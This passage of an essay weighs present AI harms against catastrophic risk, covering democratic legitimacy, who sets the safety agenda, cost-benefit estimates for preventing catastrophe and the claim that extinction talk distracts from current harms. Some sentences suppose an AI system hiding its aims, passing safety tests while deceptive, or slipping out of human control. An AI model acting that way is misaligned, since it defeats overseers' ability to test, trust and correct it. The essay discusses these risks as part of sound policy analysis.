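Present harms can also become harder to fix the longer we wait. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that a new technology is easy to change before its harms are known, but has become hard to change by the time they are. For example, a benefits agency that has dismissed half its caseworkers can't easily switch off the software that replaced them.

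The argument that the chance to prevent a catastrophe is closing depends on when dangerous systems will arrive and whether today's research would still apply to them. Someone who expects them in 2060 can let the safeguard wait, while someone who expects them within months may think it's too late for most research and push for a longer pause instead. If AI is already highly capable, a distant date is hard to believe. Still, claims that time is running out are easy to make and hard to check, and a funder who always gave in to them would never get round to the benefits software.

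### Institutions that prepare for later risks

Work on present harms also prepares us for later ones, so perhaps we don't have to choose between them. Lazar and colleagues ask why anyone should trust us to deal with the risks of future AI if we won't do the hard work of dealing with those we already have. They want institutions that reduce existing risks and can adapt as we learn about new ones.

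Narayanan and Kapoor develop this idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and expects its effects to unfold over decades. Because experts disagree deeply about where AI is going, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage and recover when something goes wrong. They would protect the free press and whistleblowers, build technical expertise in government, set up incident reporting, and strengthen defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because a handful of closely guarded systems would create single points of failure.

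Some of these fixes would clearly help with both kinds of risk. Obermeyer and colleagues found the flaw in the hospital software because they could see its inputs and results, and outside researchers need the same sort of access to check the most advanced models for deception. A legislator who has seen New York's hiring law fail also has good reason not to let AI developers decide for themselves whether a safety law covers them.

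But resilience depends on being able to recover. A hospital can find a mistake and do better with the next patients, while people who lose control of a superintelligent system may not get a second chance. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that smaller failures would come first and give us time to respond. The events of 2026 partly support them, since break-ins that fell far short of catastrophe led companies to pause. But smaller failures help only if they are visible and resemble the large one, and a system that is good at hiding its aims might give fewer warnings as it became more capable.

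Some measures could even make a catastrophe more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that several, including more competition and the open release of models, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult after an open release, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

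Anyone who defends work on present harms as preparation for future systems should choose the projects that teach us most about those systems. Testing whether a customer-service agent deceives people would probably rank high. Reforming a benefits office that presumes parents are guilty would rank near the bottom, even though it might do far more for the people AI is harming now.

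## Democratic legitimacy: who may set the priorities

At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" The summit was mainly about catastrophic risk. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads Harris as asking whose safety the summit was meant to protect.

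People who ask this often think that the current priorities are undemocratic. They may mean any of three things:

- The public worries more about present harms than about catastrophe.
- The people who set the agenda for AI safety have interests at stake, and those affected by their decisions didn't choose them.
- No public has authorised anyone to build very powerful AI.

None of these claims assumes that AI is weak, but they support different conclusions. If the public puts present harms first, a government has some reason to do the same, at least until the public changes its mind. If the wrong people are setting the agenda, others should help set it, and they might or might not put present harms first. If nobody has agreed to very powerful AI, there is a case for stopping companies from building it, which many people worried about catastrophe also want.

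### What people worry about

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025. In the 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high. When Pew asked this group to explain why in their own words, the most common answer, given by about a quarter, was the loss of human skills and relationships. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments in the United States and Britain also found more concern about immediate harms than about extinction.

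Still, many people worry about extinction. When the polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, 37% said they were very or somewhat concerned in March 2025, and 43% did in June. But the figure had been 46% in April 2023, so it is hard to see a steady trend.

Neither the Pew nor the YouGov question required people to choose between priorities. A mother might worry about her son's chatbot every day and about extinction once a year, and still want the government to spend its next million on preventing extinction. Someone else might be terrified of extinction but think public money can't reduce the risk. To learn what the public wants done first, a pollster would have to describe two uses of the same money and say roughly what each could achieve.

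People who worry about present harms may also worry about different ones from those researchers emphasise. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. Most expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation between 2025 and 2050. They were much less sure how it would affect bias and discrimination, which are central to the argument from justice. Support for regulating AI rose between the two surveys, mostly because more Republicans favoured it. ChatGPT was released during the same period.

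If public opinion can move that much in a year, it is a poor basis for lasting priorities. The argument from public opinion doesn't assume that AI is weak, but it could fail if most people came to believe that AI was dangerously powerful. Someone who puts present harms first only because the public does would have to switch if a frightening accident made extinction the public's main worry.

Elected politicians don't agree on an answer either. Wang contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk that California's legislature passed and Governor Newsom vetoed.

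### Who sets the agenda

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science policy office, object to who was setting research priorities and how narrowly those people understood the problem. They observe that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most advanced models. Lazar and Nelson thought the field receiving this funding was too technical to answer some of the most important questions. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the companies, laws and people around it. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they wanted the field to consider how to hold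 AI companies accountable and to include the values of a wider range of people.

Lazar and Nelson say that only a sociotechnical approach can limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI. This isn't an argument for putting present harms first, because a safety team could follow their advice and spend all its time on loss of control, as long as it also asked who could order a company to switch a dangerous system off.

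Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise the study of existential risk from the inside. When they wrote it, Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their target is what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs:

- It would be good for humans to develop into beings with much longer and richer lives.
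- We should maximise the total amount of well-being, however many people it takes.
- The best choice is often the one with the best expected effect on the very distant future.

Few people hold all three beliefs. Yet Cremer and Kemp argue that these beliefs shape the field's most influential definition of an existential catastrophe, as a permanent failure to reach humanity's technological potential. Under that definition, a peaceful and fair world that lasted a billion years without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as nuclear extinction would, though most people would presumably disagree.

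Cremer and Kemp write that most of the field was in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that much of its money came from a few very rich people. By their count, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had given $196 million by December 2021 for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it was about existential risk. They use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite, which is a group that has the power to make decisions and whose members are unlikely to have come from a random draw of the population. They reply to the objection that these are only scholars by arguing that the scholars were deliberately seeking influence and getting it. A report by the UN secretary-general had adopted the term "existential risk", and Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, had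 cited one of the field's leading authors.

Elected officials aren't a random sample of the public either. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 72% of the officials who gave their gender were men, and 59% of those who gave their age were born before 1961. So by Landemore's definition, giving the decision to a legislature only replaces one elite with another, although voters can dismiss the new one. This is one reason Landemore favours assemblies of citizens chosen by lottery.

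One of Cremer and Kemp's three reasons for involving many more people is that the future of humanity belongs to everybody, so anyone who wants to leave some people out of decisions about it needs a very good argument. Another is that democracies can restrain extreme proposals. For example, ordinary citizens are very unlikely to agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in humanity's chances of settling the galaxy.

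Their remaining reason is that diverse groups make better judgements. They cite a computer model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which problem-solvers look for the highest value on a long list of numbers. Each searches differently, and when one gets stuck, the next continues from there. A randomly chosen group often does better than a group of the best individual searchers, because the best searchers tend to use similar methods and get stuck in the same places. But the problem-solvers can tell when they have found a higher number. People estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe have no such check, so a diverse group might only produce a wider range of guesses. Diversity may still help people think of ways a system could go wrong, since engineers can often test whether a suggested failure is real.

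Some of this evidence favours work on catastrophic risk. Cremer and Kemp point out that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and that many experts complain the public worries too much about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They want the field to continue, and they accept that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction. Their criticism therefore applies most strongly to people who want to prevent extinction for the sake of a magnificent future, and much less to those who simply don't want eight billion people to die.

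A funder's wealth or self-interest is a reason to check its priorities, but does not show that they are wrong. This applies to funders of work on present harms too. Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harms from existing AI, started in 2021 with money from, among others, the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations, whose trustees are also unelected.

### Consent to superintelligence

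The companies building the most capable AI have never asked the public for permission to build it. In 2021, Cremer and Kemp found it odd that Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* names AI as the largest existential risk of the next century but recommends research into making it safe, when governments could delay the technology, stop it or put it under democratic control.

Calls to stop have since become much more common among people worried about catastrophe. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published its Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In July 2026 an open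 letter called *Pacing the Frontier* again addressed the speed of development.

The institute had also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64% said that superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or shouldn't be developed at all. A pollster can easily get people to agree that something should be proven safe first, and the institute had an interest in the result. Even so, only 5% supported fast development with little regulation, which is what the companies were actually doing.

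In March 2023, an earlier letter from the same institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and critics focused on present harms responded. Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, the "Stochastic Parrots" paper's four listed authors, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media. But they thought its talk of powerful digital minds fed the hype around AI and drew attention away from companies that were exploiting workers and taking artists' work. They wanted the people most affected by AI, including gig workers and migrants subject to automated border controls, to have a say.

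The 2025 statement partly addresses these concerns. It mentions lost jobs, freedom and dignity as well as extinction, and it makes public support a condition for going ahead. But it doesn't specify who counts as the public or how to measure their support, and a ban on superintelligence would not help a gig worker whose app cut her pay last week. The complaint about hype would also remain.

A demand for consent can unite people who disagree about priorities without settling their disagreement. Someone who fears extinction and someone who objects to a few companies gaining so much power could both vote for the same limit on training runs. They would probably disagree again when the legislature had to decide whether to spend its remaining money on inspecting AI laboratories or on inspecting software used in hiring.

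The companies could reply that nobody held a vote on the car or the internet, and that elected governments have had years to stop the companies and haven't. That reply is reasonable for most products but weaker for a technology whose builders say it might kill everyone, because people can't avoid that danger by not buying the product. Governments may also have failed to act because they were slow or listened too much to the companies.

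A majority vote may also be unable to authorise some risks. Suppose 60% of Americans voted to let companies expose the whole world to a 10% chance of death. The other 40% wouldn't have consented, and neither would anyone in Kenya. In most matters the losing side has to accept the result, but few people think a majority may risk the lives of those who voted against it, let alone those who had no vote. If that is right, popular support is necessary for building a system that dangerous, but not sufficient.

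### Majorities that get it wrong

Majorities can also neglect minorities. In 2013 Dutch television reported that a gang had brought Bulgarians into the country to claim benefits fraudulently. Members of parliament demanded tougher action, and the tax authority's campaign against fraud grew harsher. For years few voters took an interest in the parents it ruined, many of them from migrant families. Democratically elected politicians had made the rules. Someone who puts present harms first because they fall on the worst off should therefore be wary of also appealing to majority opinion, since she will have to choose between the two arguments if they conflict.

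Future people can't vote. This matters a great deal to longtermists, but less to anyone worried about a catastrophe that would kill people alive now, because most of those people can vote or at least protest. Children are the main exception, and they would lose the most years of life.

Another objection is that the public doesn't know enough to set priorities. The officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, even though they, unlike most citizens, could ask for a briefing. Cremer and Kemp would give citizens time to deliberate with experts before deciding, and they report that such assemblies on climate change often became more concerned and readier to act. An assembly on AI might do the same, but no one knows which harms it would focus on.

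*The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, proposes that residents decide what a system is for, what it must not do and which risks are acceptable, and that experts handle the technical details within those limits. This seems sensible for cameras in a park, but it is harder to apply to catastrophic risk. Citizens can decide whether to accept a 1% risk only if experts can say whether the risk is 1%, and the experts can't agree. Hatz and colleagues mention a study in which American voters thought AI's risks to society as a whole were both more likely and more serious than AI experts did, and we can't find out which group is right by voting.

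But leaving the decision to experts doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to choose which experts to believe when they disagree. A company that chooses for itself will be tempted to pick the ones who say its product is safe.

### Himmelreich against participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich accepts that AI should be under democratic control but doesn't think that more people should take part in more decisions about it. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, gives five objections:

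1. Participation answers no real demand for legitimacy.
2. It duplicates existing institutions.
3. It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustice.
4. It is morally short-sighted, because popular decisions overlook some things and create moral problems of their own.
5. It is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that make people call for it.

The objection about resources is a particular problem for anyone who wants to help the worst off. A single mother with two jobs can't spend her Saturdays on a citizens' panel, while a retired engineer can. More participation may therefore give more influence to people who already have plenty. Himmelreich would rather make government agencies more democratic.

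Himmelreich accepts that power needs democratic legitimation when it pervasively affects people's lives or coerces them, but he denies that AI has such an effect by itself, because it always belongs to an institution that already has the power. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) answer him partly by using his own criteria. They argue that social networks and search engines couldn't exist, let alone affect so many people, without their algorithms. They add that Dutch civil servants have often introduced systems to detect benefit fraud without any decision by elected politicians. These systems are coercive, and citizens never had a say in them.

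Wielinga and Buijsman think that people should have a voice even if the resulting decision is no better, because decision-makers who ignore the people they affect don't treat them as equals. They describe an experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that people may simply have discovered that the division was already good. Another limitation is that the experiment measured how fairly people felt they were treated, which can differ from how fairly they were treated.

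On resources, they suggest paying participants. They concede that some people still won't be able to take part, and say officials must then find another way to represent them. That concession leaves the two sides fairly close. The Dutch parents mostly needed officials to show them their files and listen to their objections, which would both reform an agency, as Himmelreich recommends, and give people a voice. Neither side offers a reason to work on benefits software before loss of control. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) also defend the general idea of democratising AI in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, though they grant that it may have real drawbacks.

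### Foundations and researchers

A government needs public authority because it can tax people and send them to prison. A mathematician who decides to study deception in language models does neither, so it would be strange to require public approval for her choice. If researchers could work only on what most people already cared about, hardly anyone would have studied biased algorithms in 2010, or the risk of extinction from AI.

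Foundations are a harder case. The political theorist Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of private power, subsidised by the American tax system and with almost no accountability. But he thinks foundations can justify themselves by trying things that governments and companies won't, such as experiments that take decades to produce results. The public can later adopt what works. This defence applies both to a foundation that funds research into loss of control and to one that funds audits of hospital software. Both would become less useful if they had to follow public opinion, since a problem that most voters already want solved is less likely to be neglected.

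Cremer and Kemp want policy recommendations to go through citizens' assemblies, because citizens will bear the risk. This is much more reasonable than requiring a vote on every research grant, which they don't ask for. But assemblies would be slow, and a government that learned of an imminent danger couldn't wait for one to meet.

The need for public authority grows as private money gets closer to public decisions. In 2023 the news site *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Congress could ignore their advice, but members who know little about AI will often rely on the advisers they already have. Congress could hire its own experts, and a foundation that funds such fellows should at least say publicly what it is paying for and what it hopes to get. The same standard should apply to a foundation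 that pays for advice on algorithmic discrimination.

An AI company needs authorisation much more than any of these funders do. A foundation that backs the wrong research wastes money that could have helped somebody, but if a company trains a system it can't control, people who have never heard of the company may die.

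## The case for putting catastrophic risk first for the sake of people alive now

Most of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe during the next decade have already been born. The best argument for putting catastrophic risk first can therefore leave the far future out:

1. An AI catastrophe could happen within the lifetimes of people now living.
2. Its probability is high enough to matter.
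3. Governments could reduce that probability at a price they can afford.
4. So they should do it, even if people who don't exist yet count for nothing.

This only means that the action is worth its cost. Anyone who ranks it above work on present harms also has to argue that the same money would do less good if spent on that work.

### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and count only disasters that kill at least five billion people. For the coming century they take the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, which combine to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. An average American's risk of dying this way within ten years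 is then about 1%, roughly ten times her risk of dying in a car accident. (Ord's figure for AI covers any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, so treating all of it as mass death probably overstates the deaths.)

Their package includes vaccines, protective equipment, a system that searches wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, arms control, and research on AI alignment and governance. The listed items cost about $320 billion over a decade, and Shulman and Thornley allow $400 billion. They assume that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

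lives saved = 0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million Americans ≈ 181,500

value = 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years ≈ $646 billion

benefit ÷ cost = 646 ÷ 400 ≈ 1.6

The $7 million is the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for the value of a statistical life, and discounting means giving less weight to benefits that arrive later. Both choices lower the package's estimated benefit. About 80% of the years of life it would save belong to Americans already alive in 2025, and their share is worth $517 billion. The ratio rises above 20 with a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic.

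The result is very sensitive to the assumed reduction in risk. The table varies it and leaves the other cautious inputs alone.

| Reduction in risk over the decade | Benefit | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $65 billion | 0.2 |
| 0.05 points | $323 billion | 0.8 |
| 0.1 points | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | 8.1 |

The package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. The 17% estimate isn't part of the multiplication, but it makes a reduction of 0.1 points believable, because the package would have to remove only about an eighteenth of the danger. If the true risk for the decade were 0.1%, the package would have to remove all of it to achieve the same reduction.

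AI also accounts for very little of the listed cost, at most $10 billion, while about $300 billion is for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic spending would pay for itself just by making another pandemic like COVID-19 less likely. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI spending would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 to be worthwhile. That seems modest, but nobody knows whether the research would achieve it.

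### AI on its own

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, does a similar calculation for AI alone, again giving future generations no weight. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction ten years from now. At most half of that risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year on reducing the risk.

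If the risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. If it is 0.1%, the best share is zero, because even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The average best share was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs the best policy was to spend nothing. So two people could accept his model and still disagree about whether to spend a huge sum or nothing, depending on how large they think the risk is and how much spending can reduce it.

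Neither calculation compares preventing catastrophe with preventing present harms. The hospital audit imagined earlier allows a rough comparison, since it saved ten lives for a million dollars, or $100,000 each. Shulman and Thornley's package would save American lives at about $2.2 million each, so the audit looks far better. But counting lives worldwide, the package would save about five million at $80,000 each, which is slightly cheaper than the audit. Which option is more cost-effective therefore depends on whether an American government counts foreign lives. It also depends on how many such audits are available, since officials would presumably run out of badly broken hospital software long before they had spent $400 billion.

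### Present people and future people

If most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people already alive, it is wrong to describe the dispute over AI priorities, as people often do, as one between those alive today and those who might live in a million years. A thirty-year-old rejected for a job by a biased algorithm could also die at forty in an engineered pandemic.

Shulman and Thornley have ties to longtermism. When they wrote the paper, Shulman advised Open Philanthropy and Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They nevertheless think the usual longtermist argument would justify policies that voters would never accept. If losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, governments should make extreme sacrifices for minute reductions in risk, for instance by cutting pensions and medical care. They want longtermists to commit to ordinary cost-benefit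 analysis in politics, partly because they expect it to reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as longtermist policy would.

Some measures would mainly benefit future people. Shulman and Thornley's main example is refuges, sealed shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. These would save hardly anyone now alive, so a government would have little reason to build them unless its citizens cared about the distant future. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would fund $1.65 billion of refuges annually. Research on whether AI systems deceive their users, by contrast, would benefit people alive today.

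### The reply to Lazar and colleagues

When Lazar and colleagues criticised the extinction statement in 2023, its defenders argued within days that extinction matters more than other AI risks because people can recover from inequality or concentrated power. They thought the risk of extinction was urgent because leading researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, expected human-level AI within a decade or two, and because controlling it might be the hardest problem humanity had ever faced.

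The point about difficulty is the better of the two, because it doesn't require the danger to be close. If powerful AI is 20 years away but learning to control it will take 25, researchers are already late. Lazar and colleagues thought that most signatories believed runaway AI was "a way off yet". Even if that was true, showing that the work could wait would also have required showing that work done early would be wasted.

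The defenders also explained why companies that feared extinction didn't shut down their data centres. A company that stopped alone would leave the lead to a less careful rival, so the defenders wanted governments to coordinate, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. The coordination problem is real, but every company can call its rivals less careful, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 without a treaty.

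### Harms that nobody is left to repair

People can't recover from every harm short of extinction. A patient who dies because triage software overlooked her doesn't recover, and a government that used AI to watch everyone might be impossible to overthrow. But after most present harms, there are still people who can compensate the victims, dismiss the officials and change the software, whereas extinction would leave no one to do so. The Dutch parents, for example, got an inquiry and a compensation scheme, though the process was slow.

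Treating irreversibility as a separate consideration risks counting it twice, because the cost-benefit calculations already include the deaths, and each death is irreversible. Irreversibility does add something when a decision-maker expects to learn more by waiting.

Suppose a regulator can approve a powerful AI system today or test it for a year first. There is a 90% chance that the system is safe and worth 100 units of benefit, and a 10% chance that it will do 800 units of damage. Approving it today is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 = 10 units, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. If the tests would reveal whether the system is safe, and a year's delay would reduce the benefit to 95, waiting is worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. But if the regulator could withdraw a bad system after only 20 units of damage, approving it today would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, slightly more than waiting.

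Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open its option value. Jones cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who find that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible. This argument doesn't depend on the interests of future generations, but it does assume that tests are informative. If a deceptive system could pass the tests, a year of testing would forfeit five units and the regulator would learn nothing.

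Waiting has irreversible costs too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. Counting only people alive now, he supposes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%:

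(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%. In Bostrom's more detailed models, some delay is often worthwhile when the initial risk is high, but usually only a few years. He deliberately leaves out future generations and doesn't present this as a complete verdict. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls arguing for faster development abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI might kill him before he is 65.

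Bostrom's 97% depends almost entirely on the hope of living for another 1,400 years, which is a lot to assume when the medical treatment it requires hasn't been invented. His argument still weakens the case for a long ban on superintelligence for the sake of people alive now. It weakens the case for funding safety research much less, since most of that research wouldn't delay superintelligence.

### Disputed facts

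People who put present harms first can reply that forecasters' estimates of the risk are unreliable, and that the estimate of how much the package would reduce it is even less reliable. Shulman and Thornley admit that they haven't fully defended their figure of 0.1 percentage points. They ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds, each consistent with what we know about ours, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand.

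Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to this kind of move in arguments for longtermism. He argues that someone who makes a strong claim about the future can't just give it a 1% chance and multiply by enormous stakes, because there are endlessly many such claims and most deserve tiny probabilities. He gives the example of a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whose 1% figure Thorstad was criticising, replied that he had used the number only to illustrate how expected value works.

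Shulman and Thornley's claim is much less exotic than the ones Thorstad attacks. Their argument leaves out the far future, which makes it acceptable to many more people but also more sensitive to errors in its guesses. A longtermist who counts trillions of future lives can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still get the same answer, but with the cautious inputs, an error of a factor of two could overturn Shulman and Thornley's conclusion.

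Another reply is that safety measures might fail or make things worse. Lazar and colleagues warn that the greatest dangers of technology have come from the people who control it, and that AI executives were proposing rules that would "further cement their power". Suppose a government required an expensive licence to train large models. Small companies and universities would give up because they couldn't afford the lawyers and tests, leaving a few big companies in control of the most powerful systems. Regulators would then depend on those companies for expertise.

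Defenders of the extinction statement answered that Hinton had left a well-paid job at Google to speak freely and that several signatories had worried about AI long before they had anything to sell. This is a fair answer to an accusation of bad faith, but a licence can protect big companies even if everyone who supported it was sincere. The objection is strong against licences and limits on open models, but it is weak against most of Shulman and Thornley's package. Searching wastewater for viruses, for example, seems unlikely to entrench an AI company. Permanent rule by a few people with very powerful AI would also be a catastrophe, so someone who fears it has a reason to design safety laws differently, but not necessarily to put present harms first.

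How much a measure reduces risk and whether it would concentrate power are questions of fact, though nobody can answer them well yet. How much concentrated power to accept in return for a lower risk of extinction is a question of values.

### Disputed values

Some objections would remain even if every input to the cost-benefit analysis were correct. For example, a state would still have obligations to people it has wronged, however good the ratio of benefits to costs.

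Others reject adding up small benefits to many people. That objection is weaker than it looks against the package as a whole, because one can justify the package to each American without counting the benefits to anyone else. It costs about $1,200 per American over the decade and reduces each person's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800, which is worth nearly $2,000 after discounting on the government's usual measure. A patient who faces certain death would still have a stronger claim.

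There is also a moral objection to the measure. People with little money will pay less to be safer, and a single average hides this difference. A mother who can't pay her rent may prefer $1,200 today to a slightly better chance of surviving the decade, without misjudging the risk. A government could charge her less and richer people more, which would make the package fairer and no less worthwhile.

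## Whether the two concerns compete for the same resources

Comparing a $400 billion package against catastrophe with audits of hospital software makes sense only if the same money could pay for either, and often it couldn't. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000, but the city doesn't fund research into loss of control, so nobody had to choose between paying him and funding that research. A foundation with a single budget for AI does have to choose between the two concerns, and so does a legislature with two weeks left in its session.

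Many people think that concern about catastrophe is already doing damage. The distraction claim is the empirical claim that attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention or resources for present harms. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, argue that treating speculative disasters as calculable draws attention and money away from concrete harms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk narrative an ideological distraction from corporate surveillance and a bubble in AI investment. (Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suspects that such claims are often really about the status of rival groups.)

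Even if the distraction claim is true, it doesn't follow that present harms should come first. When a hospital moves nurses from minor injuries to intensive care, people with sprained ankles wait longer, but the hospital may be right to move the nurses. Someone who objects to where the money is going also has to argue that present harms deserve it more. Present harms might still deserve any additional money even if the distraction claim is false.

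### The distraction argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument formally in a paper that appeared in November 2025 and came out in a journal issue in March 2026. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, gives the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation, and the institute has a stake in the answer. In their version, the argument goes like this:

1. Talk of extinction from AI increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, and lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks. It also leads politicians to concentrate on laws for future AI.
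2. If such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction, and some of the extra money could pay for work on present harms.

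AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but Swoboda and colleagues reply that tobacco and energy executives were too, and they usually played risks down. They also find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google took the feature offline, which suggests it was worried about present harm to its brand. A company that frightened people about extinction would also risk stricter regulation today.

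As for politicians, Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger can spread to others. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this achieves nothing.

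The reply about ChatGPT is plausible, though a lack of evidence that talk of extinction attracted investment doesn't show that it attracted none. The reply about Newsom is weaker, because his veto shows what he decided at the end of the session, but not how many hours lawmakers and their staff had already spent on the bill. A critic also doesn't need to show all four effects. It would be enough if talk of extinction took money from work on present harms, whatever it did to public opinion.

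Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily for their conclusion on Grunewald's 2023 work, which looked at new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the example of environmentalism. Grunewald works in AI governance and acknowledges that he is closer to the people who worry about catastrophe. His evidence covers only the months after the extinction statement, and each kind of evidence concerns a different resource.

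### Public attention

The best evidence on attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

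Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated one or more of three things: whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

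Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows the effect on their views of immediate harms. The adjusted P values account for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually call a result significant if the value is below 0.05.

| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Change | Adjusted P |
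|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| 2 | Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
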